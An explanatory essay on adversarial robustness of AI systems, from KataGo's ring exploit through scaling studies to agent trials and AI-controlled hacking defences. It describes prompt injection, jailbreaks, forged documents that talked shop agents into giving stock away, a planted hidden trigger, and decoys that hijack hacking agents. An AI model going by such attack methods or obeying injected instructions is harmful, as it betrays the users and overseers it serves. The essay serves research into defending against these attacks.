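KataGo has become much stronger since these experiments. The update log on KataGo's training site records a larger type of network in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. It also records a very strong new model in April 2026, which a contributor trained with support from the company ZhiziGo. Volunteers were still contributing over 100,000 training games a week. In August 2026 the project released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

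KataGo's log and AI Sensei's announcement don't include results against ring attacks, so they are evidence of greater skill but not of greater robustness. Networks that make fewer mistakes in complicated fights might also make fewer mistakes about rings, but the earlier transformer was vulnerable too. The May 2024 version had seemed safe from the known attacks until Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary. Showing how hard the newest networks are to exploit would require training new adversaries against them, with a stated budget.

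KataGo is still well above humans in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it by two games to one, but he started each game with two extra stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, says this handicap was worth about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

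Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he used a long standard opening to fill much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Neither report describes an encirclement. So the world's best player needed a two-stone start to win by ordinary means, while in 2022 an amateur who knew KataGo's weakness could give it nine stones and still win.

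### Whether such a program is superhuman

The title of the LessWrong post argues against calling KataGo superhuman. If strong human players can reliably beat the best program, humans have not permanently lost their lead. A commenter objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found with up to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training used. On this view, one computer program had beaten another.

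The post's author replied with an example from chess. Someone preparing to play Magnus Carlsen, long the world's best player, would study his games with a computer. If the computer found the perfect answer to one of his favourite openings and the challenger won with it, nobody would credit the computer with the win. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the score is the same whether the knowledge came from a computer, a friend or a book.

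The objector thought the scale of the search made the comparison fail. If the challenger could consult a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program to beat it, it would be doubtful whether the challenger had beaten him. The author answered that a human can't memorise millions of games, so whatever the computer finds has to be simple enough to learn and apply to new positions, like a tactic taught by a human coach. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness a generally weak player could exploit this way.

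Both sides are partly right, because "superhuman" can refer to different measures. KataGo's average-case skill is superhuman by a wide margin, and one trick is no reason to stop calling it that. Its worst-case play, against people who know the trick, was below the level of a competent amateur. Another commenter combined the two measures, describing KataGo as strongly superhuman unless its opponent knows its weakness.

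The computer's role in finding the exploit matters less for predicting a contest than the objector suggested, because people facing a dangerous AI system would also have computers and could use them to look for its weaknesses. But the objector is right about what the human victories depended on. The researchers had a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on, could run its network as often as they liked, and had enough computing power to keep going until they found something. Human players had none of this during years of ordinary games against KataGo, and they did not find the trick. An AI system that kept its weights secret and changed often would be a harder target, but the ring attack also worked against programs that the adversary never trained on, which suggests that secrecy would give incomplete protection.

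Humans face another difficulty because publishing a weakness helps developers fix it. A sarcastic commenter at the end of the discussion congratulated the researchers on helping to remove a weakness that people could have used against AI, and compared this to repairing the Death Star's exhaust port. KataGo's developers started training against the ring attack about a month after Wang and colleagues announced it, and the known version soon stopped working. People who wanted to use such a weakness against a hostile system would have to keep it secret until they needed it, or find new ones as quickly as the system could fix the old ones.

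## Whether robustness rises with general capability

If AI systems reliably became harder to exploit as they became more skilful, a capability list would not need a separate entry for worst-case robustness, because readers could infer it from the other entries. KataGo shows that this inference can fail badly, but one program is not enough to establish what usually happens as systems improve.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sets out three possibilities. If robustness improves more slowly than capability, the gap between them will widen. If the two improve at similar rates, the gap and the balance between attackers and defenders will stay about the same. If robustness improves faster, the gap will narrow. When FAR.AI published the paper in March 2023, its authors knew of no quantitative scaling law for robustness, meaning a formula for how it changes with a model's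 size or training.

Skill and robustness have no common unit, which makes their rates hard to compare. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, compares costs instead. Let $N$ be the size of a model and $B$ the effort needed to keep some kind of failure below a fixed level, and suppose that

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}.$$

A model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort if $\alpha$ is 0.5, 100 times if $\alpha$ is 1, and 1,000 times if $\alpha$ is 1.5. A developer whose budget grows in proportion to model size can therefore keep up easily when $\alpha$ is below 1, but falls behind when it is above 1. The exponent can differ between kinds of failure, and better training methods can change it.

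### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

One reason to expect robustness to lag is that it can conflict with ordinary accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove this for a simple task in which a program sorts inputs into two classes. Each input has one strong feature, which points to the right class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, which are nearly useless individually but right more than 99% of the time when averaged. An attacker may change every feature by an amount too small to flip the strong feature but big enough to make the weak ones point to the wrong class.

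A program that averages the weak features gets more than 99% of ordinary inputs right and less than 1% of attacked ones. A program that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right in both cases. No program can combine the advantages of the two. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary inputs, so a program with 99% accuracy can make mistakes on at most a fifth of those. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look just like them, with the strong and weak features in conflict, except that now the strong feature is right. The program will side with it at most a fifth of the time, which gives 19% accuracy under attack. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the program's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

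$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the inputs themselves. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern in practice. In 2022 a leading robust classifier reached 84% accuracy on ordinary images, a level less robust classifiers had reached four years earlier.

The argument does not carry over directly to zero-sum games. An image classifier's ordinary accuracy is measured with no opponent present, so the classifier can score well by relying on clues that an opponent could easily fake. In a zero-sum game, the opponent is part of the task, so perfect play is also perfectly robust. This is why the FAR.AI researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit.

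Robustness and general capability can still conflict, even in games. Poker programs can win more from weak players by taking risks that a strong player could punish, and the Go program that went through nine rounds of attack and defence became worse at ordinary Go. An AI system trying to gain power would also do a lot of work that has no opponent, such as engineering or forecasting the weather. In that work, it could learn to rely on clues that an opponent could later fake.

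### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason for optimism about the robustness of highly skilled systems. It models the set of all strategies for a game as a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents non-transitivity, the rock-paper-scissors pattern among strategies of similar strength. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles of play each beat some rivals and lose to others. It narrows towards the upper tip, where results depend mostly on skill. A system near that tip should rarely lose to anyone much weaker.

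Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle of the spinning top is extremely wide. Go, for instance, has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses artificial players that identify themselves through their early moves and then deliberately win or lose according to a table. It does not show that the spinning top narrows towards the tip, so the team tested that experimentally.

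*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) examined nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board. For most of them, the researchers generated about 1,000 players, mainly by varying how far a search program looked ahead. They computed an equilibrium mixture of these players, set aside the players in that mixture as the strongest group, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means that a player needs many different styles to avoid exploitation at that level. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 records of online xiangqi (Chinese chess) games.

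But these samples did not include opponents trained specifically to beat the strongest players. KataGo's defeats by such an opponent seem to contradict the hypothesis. The hypothesis could still be true if KataGo is far below the tip despite being far better than humans, but then it would be little help in predicting how exploitable a system is, because nobody knows how far the system is from the tip. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves point out that training can produce highly exploitable agents. For example, human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2.

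Some contests do not have this shape. One is Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. Its groups of strategies kept growing at higher levels of skill, because stronger players had to choose unpredictably among more plans. A struggle for power on many fronts might resemble Blotto more than Go, and then greater skill would not make upsets rare.

### Larger models and adversarial training

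*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports the most systematic measurements for language models. The researchers attacked ten Pythia models, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most tasks were to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and the attacker could add a short string to the text. The researchers counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it would have made anyway were not mistaken for a lack of robustness.

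Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. When the Pythia models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

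Adversarial training helped models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computing power overall because each example required more computation. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to slightly earlier. No model reliably withstood a string at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender put more into adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. However, larger models took more computing power to attack for a given amount used on defence. If that trend continued, defence would eventually require less computing power than attack, but this extrapolates from fairly small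 models.

Canale reanalysed the data for eight of the Pythia models, following a preregistered plan. The computing power needed to bring the success rate of a fixed attack on the spam task below 10% grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. This was about 0.3% of the computing power used in original training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The true exponent may be higher, because the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which probably inflated their figures.

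This result also depends on training against the right attack. After adversarial training with a much weaker attack, none of the models reached the 10% target against the strong one. In a separate experiment, Canale planted a hidden trigger in five Qwen2.5 models that made them give a fixed, hostile reply. Training on at most 256 examples that included the trigger removed the behaviour from every model, but training on 4,096 examples without it removed the behaviour from only one. A developer who does not know about a weakness may therefore find it much harder to fix than the exponent of 0.60 suggests.

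Attackers can also choose the method that a larger model resists least. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. To succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, an attack that used the model's weights to optimise its wording needed 20 times as much computing power against the largest model as against the smallest. For a less compute-intensive attack with ready-made wordings, the increase was only 2.8-fold, and the attack still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts. Much of the twentyfold increase reflects the larger model's running requirements, because the optimising attack consists mostly of running the target model repeatedly, and the largest model takes roughly fifteen times as much computing power to run as the smallest.

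Later stages of training can also undo earlier gains in robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage. The low-effort attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and on 90% after a final stage that rewarded correct answers.

### Comparisons between models

Comparisons published in 2026 give mixed results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in the material they read. As expected, attacks tended to succeed less often against models that scored higher on a difficult science test, but the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.3$). These figures imply a sample of only about a dozen models, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A model's family and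 training method seemed to matter more than its capability.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) measured the share of its normal score that an agent lost when researchers disturbed its interactions in controlled ways. More capable models tended to lose less, but on one of the two sets of tasks, the share lost differed more than tenfold between two models one point apart on an index of general capability. The ten models' robustness rankings on the two sets were also almost unrelated. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three models from one family that score the quality of other models' answers. The middle-sized model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better the larger the model was.

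*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), by contrast, uses a theoretical argument and a comparison of 21 models to support the view that robustness rises with capability. The models had to learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of which the attacker had labelled wrongly. Among models that could do the task, those with more capacity tended to tolerate a larger share of wrong labels. Models that could not learn from the examples in the first place tolerated almost none, so a system may need some minimum skill before it can be robust. Beyond that point the trend was uneven, and in one test a model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion.

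General capability is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Someone choosing between two similarly capable systems would learn much more about their robustness by attacking both.

### More time to reason

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has improved robustness more consistently than making it larger. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of longer reasoning on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker used to try to cause a wrong answer. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

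The improvement was much less reliable when it was unclear what counted as a failure. An automated attacker could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and extra reasoning did little to prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people try to get forbidden answers from o1-preview, without telling them how long the model was reasoning. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three in between, and 22.6 at the highest. Needing twice as many attempts would slow down a person but would hardly stop a program that can make thousands.

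*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning also tends to help most where there is already some robustness. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that it helps smaller, openly available models too, but makes them less robust when attackers can see the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attack can also get a model to cut its reasoning short.

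*CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on websites designed to steer them towards worse purchases. With more reasoning, the best model's share of optimal purchases rose from 52% to 90%, while a previous-generation model levelled off at about 50%. The models still chose less well than when they made the same decisions without steering, so their robustness was improving but remained below their skill.

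### When attackers improve too

Most of these experiments measure how much better a system withstands an attacker whose abilities stay the same. Real attackers also get better AI, so a system can become more robust by this measure while remaining just as easy for its current opponents to exploit.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured both sides. They had language models try to talk other language models into answering harmful requests, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first removed the attackers' own safety training, so that the attackers would not refuse to take part. More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. For most targets, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If $a$ is the attacker's score,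 $t$ the target's and $S$ the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, their typical fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = 1.73\left[\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right] - 0.79.$$

The table shows what this formula predicts for some example scores.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |
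| 90% | 80% | 65% |

Raising the target's score from 80% to 90% cuts an unchanged attacker's success rate by two-thirds. If the attacker then improves by the same amount, the rate returns to its original level. A target that stays at 80% while attackers improve becomes much easier to exploit. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will succeed less and less often as models surpass them, but this assumes that people do not use better AI tools themselves.

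Four early Llama models were much more robust than the formula predicted from their scores, probably because of their safety training, and later Llama models lost this advantage. Newer models also differ from older ones in more than capability, so some of the apparent benefit of capability may come from developers' efforts to make models safer. Panfilov and colleagues accept that a weak model trained specifically to attack could do better than expected from its test score, much as KataGo's adversary did in Go.

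### The 2023 forecasts

The FAR.AI authors also estimated when adversarial robustness would be solved, in the limited sense of preventing catastrophic exploitation. They gave a 20% chance that this would happen before transformative AI (usually defined as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen.

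They thought an early solution could come from a sudden insight or from gradual progress alongside capabilities. Exploitable weaknesses might also be a sign that existing systems were not really intelligent, in which case the weaknesses might disappear before AI became transformative. But they thought a solution in the next decade was unlikely, because researchers had made limited progress in the previous one.

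They expected a later solution partly for economic reasons. Once much of the world economy depended on vulnerable AI systems, spending on robustness might rival a country's defence budget, and AI could do some of the research. They also drew an analogy with cryptography. For a long time codebreakers defeated one cipher after another, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, is still considered secure in practice. AI developers might similarly find a defence that is hard to discover but extremely hard to break.

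The case for "never" was that better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders, so there is no obvious reason for the balance to change. Human-level intelligence is not enough to prevent exploitation, since cults have persuaded people to give up their possessions and sometimes their lives. On this view, good guarantees might be possible in a game like poker but would be much harder in open-ended settings.

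Later evidence makes an early solution look less likely, at least if transformative AI comes soon. The agents in the 2026 competition were far more capable than the language models of early 2023, yet even the most robust of them remained vulnerable to persistent attackers. Longer reasoning has improved robustness, which gives some support to the idea that weaknesses come from a lack of intelligence, but so far the improvement has been incomplete.

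The evidence is less helpful for judging whether a solution will come later or never. Canale's exponent of 0.60 suggests that resisting a known attack takes a shrinking share of developers' resources as models grow, which favours an eventual solution. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that attackers may improve just as quickly. With a solution like modern cryptography, a small increase in the computation used for defence would enormously increase the computation needed for an attack. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, doubling the computation for defence less than doubled what an attack needed.

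## AI agents facing people and programs that try to exploit them

Howe and colleagues mostly attacked models that sort short texts into two classes. Capability lists describe the skills of agents that may act for days or weeks, and an opponent can exploit an agent that earns money, bargains or breaks into computers in far more ways than a spam filter. Researchers have tested agents on all three skills while an opponent worked against them. The most informative experiments also run the same agent without an opponent, to measure how much worse it performs under attack.

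### Running a shop

Earning money is on Bostrom's list as economic productivity. In *Project Vend*, in the spring of 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program, while staff of the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

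The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

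Exploitation caused only part of the shop's loss. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which it priced below cost because it quoted prices without doing any research. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Anthropic didn't run a second shop with honest customers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from poor robustness and how much from poor business sense.

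Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the following months, when the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as its chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half.

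These figures overstate the gain in robustness. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. Meanwhile, customers had tired of asking for discounts and turned to other tricks. One employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the trial had to take back control.

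Anthropic concluded that Claudius had become much better at good-faith business but that adversarial testers could still exploit it easily. Anthropic had not added any new defences against manipulation, so the trial shows the effect of better models, tools and procedures alone.

In November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* for three weeks. Joanna Stern's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted, covers two versions of the agent. The older one, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. It took one reporter hours and more than 140 messages to persuade the agent to give everything away for a day. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and the agent cut all its prices to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and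 was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, Sonnet 4.5 took over, supervised by a chief executive agent. It refused price cuts and special requests for a while. Then the same reporter produced forged company documents, and both agents accepted them and made everything free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history had filled the model's working memory, making it more likely to lose track of its instructions. If they are right, conversation length is part of the adversary budget, and a test with short conversations would not reveal the weakness.

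Vendo, a later purchasing agent from Andon Labs, did better against a forgery. Before a conference in June 2026, the company let about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters try to break it. According to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff. But the original Claudius had also refused orders for sensitive items in 2025, while giving discounts to anyone who pressed it. A forged letter asking for free snacks would have allowed a closer comparison with the newsroom trial.

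Vendo also made mistakes when no one was tricking it. Dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that he doesn't think humans could run the office vending machine much better than the AI. His claim is about ordinary business, and he made it after Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to fool the machine.

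The shop trials are weak evidence about how an AI system would fare in a serious conflict. Losing $1,000 worth of snacks and electronics did no lasting harm, and Claudius had little reason to resist. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to behave like a friend who wants to be nice. An AI system trying to gain power would presumably care more about keeping its money. But the attackers were office workers and journalists doing it for fun, with only a chat window. A government trying to bankrupt a dangerous system could spend far more, and might have a copy of the model to practise on.

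### Bargaining and choosing in a market

An agent's opponents may also be other agents. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a year and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models were running businesses, not searching for one another's weaknesses, so this ranking is more like a poker program's tournament result than a measure of its exploitability.

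Microsoft has tested manipulation more directly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) presents a simulated market in which language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. In one version, 100 customer agents choose among 300 restaurants, each with its own agent. The measure of skill is consumer welfare, roughly how much customers gain from their purchases. Microsoft reports that GPT-5 came close to the best possible welfare when the search for restaurants worked perfectly. With most models, customers did worse when they had more options. Under Claude Sonnet 4, welfare fell from 1,800 units to 600 when the limit on search results rose from 3 to 100.

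In other tests, some business agents tried to manipulate the customers' agents. Their methods ranged from appeals to authority and popularity to prompt injection (hidden instructions). DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but strong prompt injections affected its payments to honest businesses. InfoQ (2025) reports that under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulators. The two smaller models also paid manipulators more in response to ordinary persuasion alone.

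Sonnet 4's customers lost two-thirds of their welfare when the list of restaurants was longer, while the manipulators gained nothing. Sonnet 4 would rank first among these five models for resistance to manipulation, but that ranking would not show how badly it handled having more options.

Even Sonnet 4's perfect score against manipulation covers only the tactics that Microsoft tried. Sonnet 4 was also one of the two models that ran Anthropic's shop in the second phase, when employees were still finding ways to fool the shopkeeper. The employees had months to try, and could invent a new trick whenever one stopped working.

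The market agents also strongly preferred the first proposal they received, even when better ones came later. A restaurant could exploit this to win customers by replying quickly instead of offering a better meal. Defences that look for false or malicious text would not help, because every message from the restaurant could be honest.

### Hacking computers that fight back

The best controlled evidence is on hacking. An AI intruder decides what to do next by reading what the target computer sends back, and the computer's owner can change what it sends. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduces a defence called Mantis that uses this. Mantis runs fake services that look easy to break into. Once an intruder breaks into one, Mantis adds hidden instructions to the reply. These either send the intruder through an endless series of fake folders or get it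 to open its own computer to the defender.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the Mantis defence against three hacking agents, which ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attacked three practice machines. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the machines in 134 of 150 attempts. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis worked as intended in about 95% of runs. Agents that entered Mantis's maze never tried to turn back, though a human would have recognised that continuing was futile. The machines' supplier rates all three "very easy", and Pasquini and colleagues chose them so that a failure would not simply reflect weak hacking. The agents were not prepared for such a defence, and the researchers expected attackers who knew about it to adapt.

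By 2026, planted text of this kind had stopped working against stronger agents. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 15 web applications with known security flaws, giving each model three runs per application and at most 200 actions per run. The table shows how many applications each model exploited at least once.

| Model | No defence | Fixed planted decoys | Scripted fake system | Fake system run by a language model | AgentSnare |
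|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total of 60 | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

The fixed decoys were thirteen planted items, including misleading files and hidden instructions. The agents ignored some because they were irrelevant to the attack, and dropped others after one or two checks. AgentSnare instead invents its decoys during the attack. If an intruder asks for a file that does not exist, a language model writes one that fits what the intruder seems to be looking for. A separate program records every invented fact so that later replies stay consistent. In a further test with GPT-6 Luna writing the decoys, a different attacker exploited one of the 15 applications with this program running and four without it.

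AgentSnare absorbed about half of the intruders' actions, and 648 of their 724 claims to have completed the task relied on evidence that AgentSnare had fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited more than six times as many undefended applications as MiniMax M3, but AgentSnare eliminated this advantage. The model that generated the decoys has only 4 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. As in Go, a system can defeat a much more capable one if it is trained for that contest. No intruder succeeded within the budget of three runs and 200 actions, but one with a larger budget might have.

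Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of false replies in *ATOBench* by running 225 matched pairs of attacks with five models. Both attacks in a pair had the same task, tools, budget and flaw in the target, but in one the researchers altered some of the replies that the agent saw. They counted how often the agent found the flaw, obtained real evidence of it and reported it correctly.

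| What the researchers falsified | Success with true replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|
| The first two replies showing that one user could read another's data | 45% | 40% |
| One reply that contained a leaked secret | 84% | 59% |
| Every standard reply that would have proved a database flaw | 44% | 0% |

The agents could recover from the first two kinds of falsification by checking again, because later replies were true. With the database flaw, a different form of request would still have produced the proof, but no agent found one that worked. The agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the matched attack with true replies, so an observer who judged them by their activity would have missed the failure. In a smaller experiment, doubling the time limit did not help.

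Most of these intruders did not know that the target might be deceptive. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured how much a warning helps by running the same hacking agent with two prompts, one of which described the known signs of common decoys and how to interpret them. Agents without this information identified 19% of the decoys, while agents with it identified 97% and mistook the real service for a decoy in only 0.7% of cases. Both groups saw the signs about equally often, but the uninformed agents did not recognise what they meant. The paper also reports flaws in the decoys that an intruder could use against the defender.

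A few paragraphs of instructions can therefore repair a weakness that looks severe, at least when somebody already knows about the weakness. The prompt listed signs of particular decoy programs, but AgentSnare has no such fixed signs. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested AgentSnare against the forewarned agent, running on GPT-5.4, the agent still exploited none of the 15 applications. This was not a demanding test of AgentSnare, because the same agent exploited only three applications without any defence. The warning did make the agent more careful, since 78% of its completion claims rested on invented evidence, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4 without a warning.

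Stronger intruders have appeared since. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A model this skilled might recognize AgentSnare's fabrications, but it would still have to learn about its target from replies the defender controls.

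### Hidden instructions and system cards

Hidden instructions also endanger ordinary users, whose agents read emails, websites and code from strangers. Developers therefore test their models against them and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests.

Newer models generally do better, though not on every test. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that it is a safer agent than Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting prompt injection. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On tests of coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

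OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its rules. Hidden instructions come from a third party and may ask for something that breaks no general rule, such as buying from a different shop. Resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other. Claudius refused people's requests for dangerous information, but the same people talked it into giving away its stock.

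One published comparison shows how much the number of attempts matters. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog's summary of the June card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, from tests with 200 attempts per scenario. Fable 5 is the close relative of Mythos 5 that the same card covers. If these are success rates for single attempts, and attempts succeed independently, the chance that at least one of 200 works against Fable 5 is

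$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{200} \approx 56\%.$$

If 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds against Fable 5, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. For Opus 4.8, the chance is about 99%. Fable 5's fivefold advantage on a single attempt would therefore shrink to less than twofold over 200 attempts. The true chance for Fable 5 could be well below 56% if most of the successes came from a few weak scenarios. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, Fable 5 keeps its full advantage and almost always withstands a persistent attacker.

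## Combining robustness and skill to predict who wins

To predict whether an agent will beat an attacker, a developer has to combine how often the agent wins when nobody exploits it, how likely the attacker is to find an exploit, and how much the exploit lowers the agent's chance of winning. Knowing only that the attacker has a 56% chance of getting at least one hidden instruction past the agent is not enough, because the agent might recover from the attack, or it might be too unskilled to win even without one.

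### A model with three numbers

Let $p$ be a system's chance of winning against ordinary play, $f$ the chance that its opponent finds a usable exploit in time, and $r$ the system's chance of winning if that happens. Its overall chance of winning is

$$W = (1-f)p + fr.$$

The table applies this to two invented systems. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Skilled system | Robust system |
|---|---|---|
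| Chance of winning against ordinary play, $p$ | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the opponent finds an exploit, $f$ | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Chance of winning once the opponent has an exploit, $r$ | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Overall chance of winning, $W$ | 0.702 | 0.883 |

The robust system loses ten times as often in ordinary play, but it is more likely to win overall. Writing the formula as

$$W = p - f(p-r)$$

shows why. The skilled system's exploitability costs it 0.30 × 0.96, or about 29 percentage points. It does better than the robust system only if its $f$ is below about 0.11.

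More skill would hardly help. If the skilled system never lost in ordinary play, its overall chance would rise only from 70.2% to 70.9%. Reducing $f$ from 0.30 to 0.29 would help slightly more. A weak system that wins only 10% of ordinary contests loses only about two percentage points from an $f$ of 0.30, so it would gain far more from better play than from a lower $f$.

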